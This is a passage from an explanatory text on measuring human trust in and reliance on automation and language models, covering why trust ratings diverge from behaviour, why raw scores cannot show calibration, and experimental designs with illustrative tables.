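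There is less evidence about language models. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to read health information written by either a language model or health professionals. They recorded the readers' trust ratings, eye movements, heart activity and skin temperature. A computer used these physical signals to classify the ratings as high or low with 73% accuracy. The results show that people read text they trust somewhat differently, but not whether a patient who trusts advice about her medicine will follow it.

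Fike et al. reviewed studies of AI decision support and found that few measured behaviour. Lower reported trust did not consistently change how much people relied on the AI. If a warning label lowers trust ratings, its designer therefore can't assume that it also stops people from following bad advice.

### Why ratings and behaviour diverge

A busy person may use a system she distrusts because she can't do everything herself. The aviators' response to prompts fits this explanation, but the wider evidence on workload is mixed. Among the studies Patton reviewed, harder tasks raised trust in one, lowered it in another and left it unchanged in a third. Perceived difficulty may matter more than actual difficulty. When Patton changed only how hard the ship-spotting task seemed, perceived workload still influenced whether people used the aid.

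Patton notes that someone who has to depend on a system she distrusts may feel more stress and spend more time checking it. These effects would not show up in a log of behaviour. For example, the staff of two control rooms could use an alarm equally often, and a trust questionnaire might be the only sign that one group is uneasy about it.

Effort can also stop people from using a system they trust. A programmer may be sure that her coding assistant would rename a variable correctly, but rename it herself because writing the request would take longer. Her low use of the assistant for small edits is therefore weak evidence of how much she trusts it.

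Self-confidence also matters for reliance, and people judge their own ability poorly. In Patton's warehouse experiment, students matched 93% of packages correctly in the easy version and 81% in the hard one, but their confidence and their use of the alert hardly changed. In the ship experiment, people's accuracy without the aid was unrelated to how often they switched it on, although the aid raised average accuracy from 26% to 43%.

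Students who first did the warehouse task by hand later chose the alert more often than those who started with the alert. Neither rating explains this effect. The average difference between self-confidence and trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 1.00 and 1.03 points. Patton tentatively suggests that doing the work by hand first makes the benefit of the alert more obvious.

A single trust rating at the end of a task can also hide the link between trust and reliance, because trust may change during the task. Suppose a person's trust is 80 out of 100 for the first half of a session, when she accepts 90% of a system's advice. The system then starts to fail, her trust drops to 40, and she accepts 30%. Her final rating is 40 and her average acceptance is 60%. Someone who used the faulty version first could also average 60% but finish with a rating of 80. A researcher who compared final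 ratings with average acceptance would find the same reliance at ratings of 40 and 80, even though both people relied on the system more when they trusted it more.

Many studies also measure what people intend to do instead of what they do. Trust scores predicted intentions well in the studies by McGrath and colleagues, but a reader can say on a questionnaire that she would follow the phone-plan assistant without having to sign a contract.

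Reliance can also affect trust. Patton cites Thomas Sheridan's suggestion that depending on a machine makes people trust it more, because they want to trust what they depend on. A correlation between a final rating and earlier use might then show only that people came to trust the system because they were already relying on it.

### Why a raw score can't show calibration

Calibration, in Lee and See's sense, is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Suppose a user rates her trust in a chatbot at 5 out of 7, and the chatbot answers 69% of her questions correctly. The rating and the accuracy have no common unit, so comparing them can't show whether she trusts the chatbot too much. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%, which would indicate overtrust. The usual rescaling, which treats the lowest answer as 0%, gives 67%, which would indicate distrust.

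The right level of trust in an 80% accurate chatbot also depends on how accurate the user would be without it and how serious a mistake would be, so a better conversion wouldn't solve the problem. A user who would get 60% of the answers right on her own has good reason to follow the chatbot, but one who would get 95% right does not.

Trust ratings also depend on more than the machine's accuracy. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did a memory task with an automated adviser and rated their trust after each of 40 trials. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong. Two people who saw the same mistakes could therefore give different ratings, depending on how often they still answered correctly.

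One simple remedy is to ask people how many of the system's next 100 answers they expect to be right, as in the translation app example. But this measures a belief about performance, so it should accompany the trust questions, not replace them.

### Varying the system and recording each choice

Researchers can avoid the missing unit by changing the system's accuracy and checking whether the ratings follow. Suppose a company tests a chatbot at three levels of accuracy, with a plain interface for some users and a polished one for others:

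| Accuracy | Mean trust, plain interface (1–7) | Mean trust, polished interface (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 75% | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The full results show that users of the plain version adjust their trust to the chatbot's accuracy, while users of the polished version barely do. A test at 90% accuracy alone would have found no difference between the interfaces. This comparison doesn't require deciding how much accuracy a rating of 5 stands for. However, it can't show whether ratings are too high or too low overall, since adding a point to every rating in one column would not change how well the ratings follow accuracy.

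The comparison should use the accuracy each person saw. People can respond only to the performance they see, and in a short session a 90% accurate system may happen to make several mistakes and a 75% accurate one almost none. Changing the accuracy partway through would also show how quickly trust adjusts.

A researcher can measure whether reliance is appropriate by having people answer each question alone, see the system's advice and then give a final answer, as in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. The researcher can then see which advice each person accepted. Suppose three people each receive 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right. Every question has two possible answers, so rejecting the advice means choosing the other one.

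| Person | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Advice followed overall | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 75 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 80% | 90 |
| Jon | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 68 |
| Kim | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 80 |

A rate of use that equals the system's accuracy is a poor standard for good reliance. Iris and Jon both follow 80% of the advice from a system that is right 80% of the time, so both may look perfectly calibrated. But Jon accepts right and wrong advice equally often, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. He would do better to follow all the advice, as Kim does. Patton notes that people working with automation often do worse than the automation would alone.

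Such an experiment can also test whether trust comes before reliance. If people rate their trust and self-confidence before each piece of advice appears, the researcher can check whether the ratings predict the next choice or only reflect the last one. Since frequent questions about trust may make people more cautious, a comparison group should make the same choices without giving ratings.
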